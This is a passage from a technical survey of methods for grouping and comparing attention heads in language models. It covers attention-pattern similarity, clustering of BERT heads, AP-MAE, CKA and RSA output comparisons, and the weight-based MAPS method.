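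The 0.99 is also the lowest score that two such rows can get. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, proved that if both rows give the first token at least a share $s$ of their attention, where $s$ is more than half, their cosine similarity cannot fall below

$$1-\frac{(1-s)^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$$

For $s=0.8$, this is 0.94. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average share was 0.84, counting only attention to the first 64 tokens. Many pairs of its heads would therefore look nearly identical, whatever else they attend to.

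Dropping the first token can also reverse which of two heads is more similar to a third. Papamichalis and Ruane give this example:

| Head | First token | Second token | Third token | Last two, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Q** | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **R** | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2, 0.8 |

With the first token included, P is closer to R (cosine 0.996) than to Q (0.969). Without it, P and Q are identical, while P and R have a cosine similarity of 0.47. To see how often this happens, Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each of ten models. Dropping the first token (or its equivalent in a vision model) changed which of two heads was closer to the third in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. If the results with and without the token were unrelated, they would differ 50% of the time.

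Neither choice is right for every purpose. Papamichalis and Ruane pruned the 20% of heads that had the closest match elsewhere in the model, on the theory that these were redundant, and measured the rise in perplexity:

| Model | Before pruning | First token kept | First token dropped | Random heads (two draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 187 and 296 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 54 and 47 |

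In each model, one choice beat random pruning and the other was far worse than random. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that attention to the first token is informative when it varies a lot between heads and is noise when nearly all heads attend to it. They turned this into a rule and tested it on three new models. The rule was right for one model and wrong for another, and the third was too close to the boundary for a prediction.

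They also propose using the Aitchison distance, which separates the two kinds of difference. It takes the logarithm of each weight other than the first token's, subtracts the average of these logarithms, and computes the ordinary distance between the two resulting lists. It depends only on the ratios between weights, so rescaling doesn't change it. P and Q are at distance 0, and P and R are at 1.96. However, a tenfold difference between two tiny weights counts as much as one between two large weights, even though tiny weights barely affect what a head writes. Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping the first token. The Jensen-Shannon divergence without that token ranks pairs of heads in almost the same order (a rank correlation of about 0.96 or more), though the two measures disagree about the nearest neighbour of 13% to 27% of heads.

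### Maps and classes from BERT

Much of the early work on attention patterns used BERT, a 2018 model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Its input starts with a special token, and a separator token follows each passage.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia and, for each pair of its 144 heads, added up the Jensen-Shannon divergences between the two heads. They then plotted the heads as points so that the distances between them matched these divergences as closely as possible. Heads from the same layer were often close together. They also picked out several clear clusters by eye, many of which matched behaviours they had already identified, such as attending to the next token or to the separator.

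In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to separators. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. In one head that linked direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions. Separators in BERT therefore seem to act much like the first token in later models, and they cause the same problem for comparisons.

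Papamichalis and Ruane tested how much this matters by clustering heads on the same kind of distances, with and without the special tokens. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.01 and 0.05. With the special tokens, one cluster closely matched the 68 heads that gave most of their attention to separators. Without the special tokens, that cluster mostly broke up, which is unsurprising because the analysis had removed the feature these heads shared. This doesn't make the group any less real. However, the rest of the grouping wasn't preserved either.

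Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted patterns by their appearance. They looked through many of BERT's patterns and settled on five classes:

- vertical: columns of attention, almost always on the special tokens
- diagonal: attention to the previous or next token
- vertical and diagonal: a mixture of the two
- block: attention within each of two sentences
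- heterogeneous: everything else

They labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would mean no errors). They then used it to estimate how common each class was in versions of BERT trained for different tasks. The heterogeneous class, which they thought most likely to capture meaningful relations between words, made up 32% to 61% of patterns, depending on the task. The classifier labels one pattern on one input, so a head can belong to different classes on different texts. The heterogeneous class is also defined only by not fitting the others, so its members may have little in common.

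Later work showed that a head's class also depends on how attention is measured. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) used Kovaleva and colleagues' labelled patterns to classify the heads that survive heavy pruning. When it weighted attention by the length of the vectors that the heads read, attention to special tokens shrank and more patterns counted as diagonal. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced each position's content back to the original words. By the later layers, each position's vector contains information from many words, so a head that reads from one position indirectly reads from many words. Measured this way, heads with vertical and diagonal patterns behaved much like heterogeneous ones, and only the block pattern remained visible, in the first four layers.

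### Clustering on distance features

Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, replaced the hand labels with k-means clustering. They described each of the 384 heads in BERT-large by 21 numbers. Four are the head's average attention to the opening marker, the separator, commas and full stops. One is the attention that tokens give to themselves. The other 16 measure how far away the head reads. For a text of $L$ tokens divided into $N=16$ distance ranges, the number for range $i$ is

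$$F(i)=\frac1L\sum_{s=1}^{L}\ \sum_{t=iL/N}^{(i+1)L/N}A_{s,\,s\pm t}$$

In a 128-token text, each range covers eight tokens. The $\pm$ sums attention to the left and right, so a head that attends to the previous token gets the same features as one that attends to the next token. Clark and colleagues had found strong heads of both kinds in the smaller BERT.

Guan and colleagues averaged the features over 1,000 question-answering texts, plotted the heads in two dimensions, saw four clusters and set $k$ to 4. They then deleted the heads one type at a time and measured the accuracy of the model, which was trained for question answering. In a second test, they kept the heads but made them attend equally to every token. The intact model's accuracy was 82.9%.

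| Type | Heads | Mostly found in | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy with equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (spread widely) | 100 | early layers | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal (nearby tokens) | 102 | almost all layers | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | middle layers | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical (special tokens) | 51 | late layers | 81.4% | 53.2% |

(The head counts follow from the published percentages, except that the diagonal share must be 26.56%. The printed figure of 25.56% leaves four heads unaccounted for.)

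Deleting the diagonal heads did far more damage than deleting the dense heads, even though the two groups are almost the same size, so the types differ in more than appearance. Making the vertical heads attend equally to everything did much more damage than deleting them. This fits Clark and colleagues' explanation that a head that reads from a separator adds little, but forcing it to read from every word adds noise to the residual stream.

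Guan and colleagues also blocked attention either within sentences or between them. Accuracy with the diagonal heads was still 82.3% without attention between sentences, but fell to 17.0% without attention within them. These heads therefore rely mainly on attention within sentences, as their local patterns suggest.

The evidence that there are exactly four types is weaker. Over 94% of heads kept their cluster when Guan and colleagues refitted the clustering on random halves of the data, but three or five clusters were stable too. They preferred four because of the plot and because people could interpret the result. When Pomerants and colleagues repeated their clustering on a second protein model, ESM-C, one standard check favoured three clusters and another favoured two. They chose three, also because the clusters were easier to interpret.

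The features also limit which types of head the clusters can separate. Guan and colleagues measured only distance and attention to special tokens. An induction head attends to wherever the last match was, so its average over 1,000 texts could look much like that of any other head that attends to distant tokens.

### AP-MAE, a vision model for attention patterns

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to find the features itself. The network, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern – Masked Autoencoder), treats an attention pattern as a greyscale image and learns by reconstructing images with missing parts. Its encoder turns the visible parts into vectors, and its decoder uses these vectors to fill in the gaps. The decoder can only do this well if the encoder captures the overall structure of the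 image.

The patterns came from StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code. Katzy and colleagues used the versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, which have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. They gave the models Java files with a few tokens missing and cut every input to 256 tokens, so each pattern was a 256 × 256 image. AP-MAE divides this image into patches of 32 × 32 and discards those above the diagonal, where StarCoder2 cannot attend. Training hides half of the remaining 36 patches. Katzy and colleagues trained one AP-MAE for each model, using 72 million patterns and less than 100 hours of GPU time. They kept only patterns from correct predictions, in case unusual patterns from wrong ones disrupted the training.

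The first-token problem came up here too. A few tokens receive most of the attention, so a network that minimises its reconstruction error on the raw weights can do well by predicting only those few accurately. If the error is squared, predicting 0.8 for a weight of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, while predicting 0 for a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.000001. Katzy and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of every weight, which preserves the order of the weights but shrinks the gaps between large and small ones. An identical network trained without this step produced corrupted patches in place of the hidden ones, whereas the network trained with it reconstructed the main structures.

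They then tested each AP-MAE on patterns from the other two models. The table gives the average reconstruction error, in thousandths:

| Trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3B** | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| **7B** | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| **15B** | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

Katzy and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal because the differences are often smaller than one standard deviation (between 2 and 4 on this scale). That is fair for the two smaller models, where the error rises by 7% to 9%, but between the 15B model and the other two it rises by 22% to 40%. The three models belong to one family, so these results don't show whether AP-MAE would work on a different design.

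### What AP-MAE found in StarCoder2

To look for recurring patterns, Katzy and colleagues collected 110,000 attention patterns from every head. The inputs covered ten kinds of code completion, such as variable names, numbers, closing brackets and line endings, plus sequences of random tokens. The encoder turned each pattern into a list of 512 numbers. They compressed each list to eight numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar patterns close together. They then used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to find dense regions of patterns. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it can leave outliers unassigned.

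The 15B model alone produced 211 million patterns, too many to cluster together, so Katzy and colleagues clustered each head's patterns separately. This lists the different patterns each head produces on different inputs, but it does not sort heads into types, because clusters from different heads have no defined relation to each other. The same encoder processed all of a model's heads, so one could cluster a sample of patterns from all of them together, but Katzy and colleagues chose not to subsample.

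Guan and colleagues reported that each head has a consistent pattern across inputs and described it by a single average. The cluster counts for StarCoder2's 3B model roughly agree with this, since most heads had only a few clusters. In the 7B model, many heads had far more, especially in later layers, and Katzy and colleagues' colour scale for the number of clusters in a head is marked up to 200. An average over that many patterns might not resemble any of them. Katzy and colleagues suggest that some heads produce more varied patterns as models grow, but the 15B model had fewer highly varied heads than the 7B model. The counts also depend on HDBSCAN's settings, such as the minimum number of patterns in a cluster.

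Some of the patterns were familiar, including vertical lines and diagonals. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to an induction head, but its strongest attention is on the last few tokens, and they did not test it on repeated text. They also found squares with strong diagonals, in various sizes and heads, which they believe nobody had described before. The squares did not appear on random tokens, so Katzy and colleagues suggest that the squares indicate meaningful computation. They may be related to Kovaleva and colleagues' block class, which also consists of squares, though Katzy and colleagues do not compare the two.

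Two similar square patterns ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which represents an image as a whole and so encodes the same motif differently at different sizes. But if the two examples came from different heads, clustering each head separately would have put them in different clusters anyway.

### Predicting and changing StarCoder2's completions

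Katzy and colleagues next tested whether the clusters could predict if a completion was correct. For each completion, they recorded which cluster every head's pattern fell into, then trained a classifier on these records. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 60% of the time for variable names, true/false values and text strings. It did best on line endings, where it reached just over 70% for the 15B model. The patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, but not much for most tasks. Katzy and colleagues did not compare the classifier with simpler signals, such as the probability the model gave its own answer.

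Katzy and colleagues also used a standard method called SHAP to compute how much each head contributed to the classifier's decisions. A small number of heads accounted for most of the contribution, and these differed between tasks. The researchers then set the outputs of selected heads to zero in StarCoder2. They removed heads that pointed towards a correct answer, heads that pointed towards a wrong one, heads with almost no influence on the classifier, or random heads. Each test used 1,000 completions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

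Removing a few of the most influential heads improved the results. The largest gain was for line endings in the 15B model, where correct completions rose by 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. For text strings, the largest gain was 112 completions, in the 3B model. The gains would be smaller in normal use, because half the answers in the test set were wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time, and removing heads corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates as in the best case, accuracy would rise by at most 2.7 points.

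Removing more heads led to a sudden collapse, in which every correct answer became wrong and no wrong answer became right. In the 3B model, this happened on text strings after removing 200 heads that pointed towards correct answers, or 100 that pointed towards wrong ones. On line endings, it happened after removing 400 and 200, respectively. Removing random heads or heads with little influence caused a gradual decline.

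The classifier therefore identified heads that matter to the model without showing whether they help or harm. Removing a few heads improved accuracy whether they pointed towards correct or wrong answers. If the direction reflected a head's causal role, removing heads that pointed towards correct answers should have reduced accuracy. Katzy and colleagues speculate, without testing it, that several circuits compete to produce the answer, so that removing a few heads resolves the competition and removing many destroys the last working circuit. Part of the collapse in accuracy after removing many heads might also come from the loss of constant offsets, a problem with zero ablation that Wang and colleagues warned about.

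These results all come from Java files cut to 256 tokens. Katzy and colleagues chose code because a parser can find thousands of comparable places to test, which is harder in prose. The patterns may well differ in prose. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that BERT gives its special tokens much less attention in code than in English.

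## Can heads be grouped by what their outputs represent?

Attention patterns show where a head reads, not what it writes. Researchers can compare heads' outputs instead, which is easy within one model because every head adds its output to the same residual stream. *HydraHead* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Most layers contain at least one pair of heads whose outputs are nearly perpendicular, so the heads in those layers are not all copies of one another.

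The same comparison is meaningless across models, because two models can represent the same information along unrelated directions. The fifth coordinate of one model's residual stream therefore has no counterpart in the other's. Comparing the shorter vector inside each head, before $W_O$, doesn't solve this problem. Li and Shen showed that an invertible matrix can change that vector without changing what the model does.

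### Comparing relations between prompts

Two heads with unrelated coordinates can still agree on which prompts are alike. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used this idea to compare networks with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). To apply it to two heads, run $n$ prompts through both, stack their outputs as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's average. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then contain the dot product between every pair of prompts. The usual linear version of CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices:

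$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose that head A outputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on two prompts, while head B outputs (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0 on each prompt. But the dot products between prompts are the same for both heads,

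$$K=L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so their CKA is 1.

Two prompts are too few for a test, because any two heads whose outputs differ between the prompts get a CKA of 1. If we add a third prompt on which A and B both output (0, 0), their CKA is still 1. But a head C that outputs (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −2) distinguishes only the third prompt from the others, and its CKA with A is 0.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience. It also builds a table of similarities between prompts for each head, then correlates the two tables, counting each pair of prompts once:

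$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B)=\rho\big(\{S^A_{ij}\}_{i>j},\ \{S^B_{ij}\}_{i>j}\big)$$

$S^A_{ij}$ is often the cosine similarity between head A's outputs on prompts $i$ and $j$, and $\rho$ is often Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, leaves both choices open. One of the tables can also come from a source other than a head, such as brain recordings or a researcher's hypothesis about which prompts belong together.

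### What CKA ignores

Rotating or reflecting a head's outputs, or multiplying them all by a constant, doesn't change its CKA with another head. This is useful for comparing models, because their directions are arbitrary. Bali and colleagues, for instance, use CKA to compare the residual streams of refits. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to extend the invariance to all invertible linear transformations, because a measure with that invariance couldn't distinguish between any two heads whose outputs had at least as many independent dimensions as there were prompts.

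Within one model, the same invariance can hide differences that matter to later layers. A layer that reads along the first coordinate would respond to head A but not to head B. Reflections are a worse case, because a head that copies and a head that writes the exact negative have a CKA of 1 and a cosine similarity of −1. Clustering by CKA could therefore put Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in the same group, as clustering by attention pattern would.

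Heads can also be perpendicular and still predictable from each other. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear regressions that predict one head's activations, such as its keys, from those of other heads, using about 30,000 tokens. A few heads often give a good approximation. Such a regression would predict head B perfectly from head A, despite their cosine similarity of 0. Early in training, the strongest predictive links are between heads in different layers, but after 50,000 to 100,000 steps most are between heads in the same layer.

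### Weaknesses of CKA, and corrections

A single unusual prompt can dominate CKA. Suppose one head outputs 1 on 50 prompts and −1 on another 50. A second head has the same output on 99 of these prompts but outputs 100 instead of 1 on the remaining one. The CKA between the two heads is only 0.04.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. Take a centred set of outputs, make a copy, and move some of the copied points a distance $c$ in one direction. Let $S$ be the points that stay put and $\rho$ their share of the total, at most one half. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

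$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{PR}$$

$PR$ is the participation ratio in its more common form, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The formula also holds when $S$ is a single point, because moving one point away from the others is the same as moving the others away from it. In the example above, moving the outlier ever further away would bring CKA down to 0.01.

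Davari and colleagues also drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though every point kept its position relative to the rest of its cube. They then trained an image classifier to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its answers the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them look different. When they made charts of the CKA values resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot, the accuracies were 85.5% and 85.7%.

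Davari and colleagues built these networks to produce misleading CKA values. They write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, since many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied, and they recommend using several measures together. RSA with cosine similarities and ranks is one reasonable addition, because an outlier among 100 prompts affects only 99 of the 4,950 pairs. The weakness does matter for some work on attention heads. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) reports that a modified attention mechanism lowers the CKA between heads and takes this as a sign of greater functional diversity, but a few extreme outputs could produce the same drop.

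CKA and RSA also depend on the choice of inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives a four-neuron example in which two versions of a representation that differ only by an arbitrary angle can have a CKA of about 0.82.

CKA can also be too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations have a positive score on average, which grows with their width and shrinks with the number of inputs. For random outputs on $n$ prompts, spread evenly over $d$ directions, the average is roughly $d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated heads with 128 directions each would score about 0.56 on 100 prompts and 0.11 on 1,000. Real heads usually vary along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. Searching for the best match raises scores further, because comparing every head in a model of 5,120 heads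 with every head in another model of the same size gives about 26 million chances of a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct similarity scores by shuffling the prompts for one of the two representations, which destroys any real correspondence, and recomputing the score many times. A score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. Researchers who report the best match among many pairs must also take the best match in each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to earlier evidence that vision and language models are converging on the same representations, most of the convergence measured by CKA-like scores disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

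Other corrections change the formula. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a widely used correction for small numbers of inputs underestimates CKA when researchers record only some of the neurons. This matters less for attention heads than for brains, because researchers can record a head's full output. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a related measure with an estimator that is right on average.

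### Concept heads and function-vector heads

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) used RSA to test whether the heads that represent a concept consistently are also the heads that produce the answer. It covered seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each prompt had three or five solved examples followed by a query. There were three prompt formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (French or Spanish), and multiple choice in English. Each concept had 50 prompts in each format, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

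They ranked every head in two ways. The first used a concept RSA score, which is the correlation between two tables covering every pair of prompts. One table contains the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for the two prompts, and the other contains a 1 if the prompts share a concept and a 0 if they don't. For example, suppose there are four prompts, which test antonyms and plurals, each as an open-ended question and as multiple choice. A head whose outputs are identical within each concept and perpendicular between concepts scores 1. A head whose outputs are identical within each format and perpendicular between formats scores −0.5.

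The second ranking used activation patching. Opiełka and colleagues corrupted the examples so that they no longer illustrated the concept, replacing "hot → cold, big → small" with "house → cold, eagle → small". They then inserted the head's average output $\bar a$ from intact prompts into a run on the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$. The head's effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$, averaged over prompts:

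$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

Heads at the top of the patching ranking are function-vector heads, which some researchers think contribute more than induction heads to learning from examples. Opiełka and colleagues use the name "concept-vector heads" for those at the top of the RSA ranking. Adding up the outputs of the top few heads gives a function vector for the patching ranking and a concept vector for the RSA ranking.

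The two rankings shared few of their top heads. For comparison, the table includes the number that two random selections would share on average:

| Model | Shared in top 20 | By chance | Shared in top 100 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are largely distinct. This is true of the top 20 heads in each ranking, but the top 100s share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the rankings are related. Part of the reason may be that both kinds of head are most common in similar layers.

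Function vectors depend heavily on prompt format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within either format, function vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across concepts. Concept vectors averaged 0.55 by the same measure and clustered mainly by concept. This clustering is partly a result of how the heads were chosen, since the RSA ranking selects for it.

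A steering experiment gave a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote new prompts with three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two translations into French. The model would normally continue with a translation. They added a function vector or a concept vector for the first concept to the residual stream and measured whether the model switched to that concept. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. These tokens gained the most, in percentage points:

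| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" and "dou", which begin French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across 100 prompts per concept, function vectors generally had larger effects when they came from the same format as the new prompts, but often failed when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects but changed the model's predictions more consistently. In Spanish prompts, concept vectors for antonyms taken from English made the model favour Spanish antonyms, so they did more than promote English words.

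Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can trigger the task without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the task for function-vector heads to carry out, or might be a separate backup, but didn't test either idea.

Patching within a single format could favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues patched outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. The five strongest heads always included one to four of the original top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. The evidence is weak for patches from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, where no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02. Separately, the RSA score is higher for heads that represent all seven concepts,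 so it could miss a head that handles only antonyms.

Concept heads do matter when many are removed. Pinier and colleagues ranked heads in 17 models with similar methods, using a task of predicting the next item in patterns such as AAABAAA. They then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did, and removing concept heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more.

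### Comparing heads with brain recordings

Pinier and colleagues also used RSA to compare heads with human brains, which share no coordinates with a language model. They had EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from people solving the same eight kinds of pattern. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for each pair of patterns, then correlated these similarities with those between the brain signals for the same pairs. They clustered the 20 best-matching heads in Llama 3.1 70B by their attention to the items in the sequence. The clusters contained nine "novelty" heads, seven "repetition" heads and four others.

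Eight patterns form only 28 pairs, and the model has 5,120 heads. Even if all the values were independent and no head resembled the brain, the best head would be expected to score about 0.6 by chance. The clusters also aren't specific to brain-like heads. Across all 17 models, Pinier and colleagues counted the heads whose attention correlated with each cluster's average profile at 0.5 or more. The novelty profile matched 46.7% of all heads and 44.4% of the 20 most brain-like heads in each model. The repetition profile was slightly more common among the brain-like heads, at 22.6% against 17.5% of all heads. Pinier and colleagues used the brain comparison to select the heads, but they grouped them by attention.

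### Other groups based on outputs

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) compared each BERT head's outputs within a text by computing their dot products for every pair of 128 tokens. In the last layer, most heads produced similar outputs for tokens that were close together, often in the same sentence. One head instead produced similar outputs for identical words anywhere in the text, such as "airport" at positions 1 and 109. The paper described these differences but did not sort the heads into clusters.

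They also found that a head's strongest pairs in a given text mostly shared one token, which tended to differ between heads. They interpret this as specialisation, but dot products grow with vector length, so a single token with an unusually long output could produce the same result.

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, represents both in the same space, so researchers can describe a head's output by finding phrases that match it. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeAR* for the last four layers of a CLIP image model. They clustered the phrases with HDBSCAN, found 12 groups of concepts, and kept five: colour, shape, texture, object and location. For each head, they computed the share of its phrases closest to each concept, then calculated the entropy of these shares with the same formula as for attention entropy, using base-2 logarithms. A head whose phrases are all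 about colour has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between colour and shape has an entropy of 1. Ma and colleagues call heads with low entropy attribute heads, those with high entropy generalization heads, and the rest mixed heads. One head in the last layer matched phrases about places, such as "Photo taken in Tokyo, Japan", and another matched phrases about colours. Ma and colleagues used clustering only to group the phrases, and sorted the heads into three types by dividing the continuous entropy score into ranges.

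*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) clusters the heads themselves by how much each one contributes to the answer on each image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, the heads with a noticeable contribution formed two main clusters, one of heads that contribute on most images and one of heads that contribute only on some. Different images of the same object tended to rely on the same heads. The clusters group heads by when they contribute, so two heads that write very different vectors can be in the same cluster.

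## Can a head's function be read from its weights?

Attention patterns and outputs depend on the texts that researchers run through the model. A head that responds only to chess notation will appear inactive on a thousand pages of Wikipedia. Its weights don't depend on the text, so researchers can compute a signature from them without choosing inputs and usually without running the model. Some signatures come from perturbing the weights during training, but the methods below need only the finished model. The drawback is that a head's weights determine what it would do with any vector, but not which vectors it will receive.

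### MAPS: turning the OV circuit into a table of tokens

Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads already worked from weights, but for a single behaviour. Elhelo and Geva extended the approach to 20 behaviours with a method called MAPS, published in December 2024. They multiply the OV circuit by two other matrices from the model. The embedding matrix $E$ holds the starting vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the unembedding matrix $U$ converts a vector into logits:

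$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it reads token $s$. Here is part of an invented head's matrix:

| | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| **Egypt** | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| **Chile** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

To score a head for a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva take a list $D$ of pairs $(s,t)$ and count how often $t$ is among the $k$ highest scores in row $s$:

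$$\phi=\frac{\text{number of pairs in } D \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{|D|}$$

If these were the only columns, the invented head would score 2/3 with $k=1$, because it maps Chile to Paris. With $k=2$ it would score 1. Elhelo and Geva used $k=10$ for most relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, which have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. They used $k=25$ for two Llama-3.1 models, which have about 130,000. For copying, they used $k=1$ in the first group and $k=3$ in the Llama models. In every model except Llama-3.1 70B, they also passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward block, as Gould and colleagues did, unless the head was in the first layer.

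The 20 relations include facts (country to capital), grammar (verb to past tense), translation and simple operations on words, such as finding the first letter. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. A Pythia head needs to place only 5 of the 32 capitals in its top 10, but a random ranking would put a given capital there only 0.02% of the time. Elhelo and Geva also scored random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread as the real OV circuits. None passed in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

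Unlike attention patterns and CKA, MAPS preserves the sign of what a head writes, so looking for a row's lowest scores instead of its highest reveals heads that suppress a relation. In GPT-2 small, MAPS labels all three of Wang and colleagues' Name Movers as copying names and both Negative Name Movers as suppressing them. Wang and colleagues had run a very similar test on the same heads, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. MAPS also flags 21 other heads that copy names, including six of the circuit's backup heads, but misses one backup Name Mover and one backup Negative Name Mover.

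### Comparing the scores with real outputs

Elhelo and Geva then checked whether heads behave as their weights suggest. They ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and tested whether "London" was among the top tokens in each head's actual output at the last position. They correlated the results with the relation scores across all heads, once with the head forced to read only from "England" and once with its normal attention. Some of the correlations for Llama-3.1 8B were:

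| Relation | Reads only the source word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| First letter of a word | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last letter of a word | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location (chef → kitchen) | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Forcing the head to attend to one word closely imitates the calculation of $M$, so high correlations in that column mostly confirm that the vector for "England" still resembles its embedding when it reaches the head. Letting the head attend normally is a harder test, and some correlations are much lower. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying falls from 0.88 to 0.45.

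Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promotes the name only 23% of the time, compared with 92% on a prompt that lists examples of names being copied. The weights correctly show that the head can copy names, but it does so only when it attends to the name.

Words that the model splits into several tokens have no row of their own in $M$, but the estimates also hold for them. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention condition, the correlation for these words was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower.

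### Removing the heads that MAPS finds

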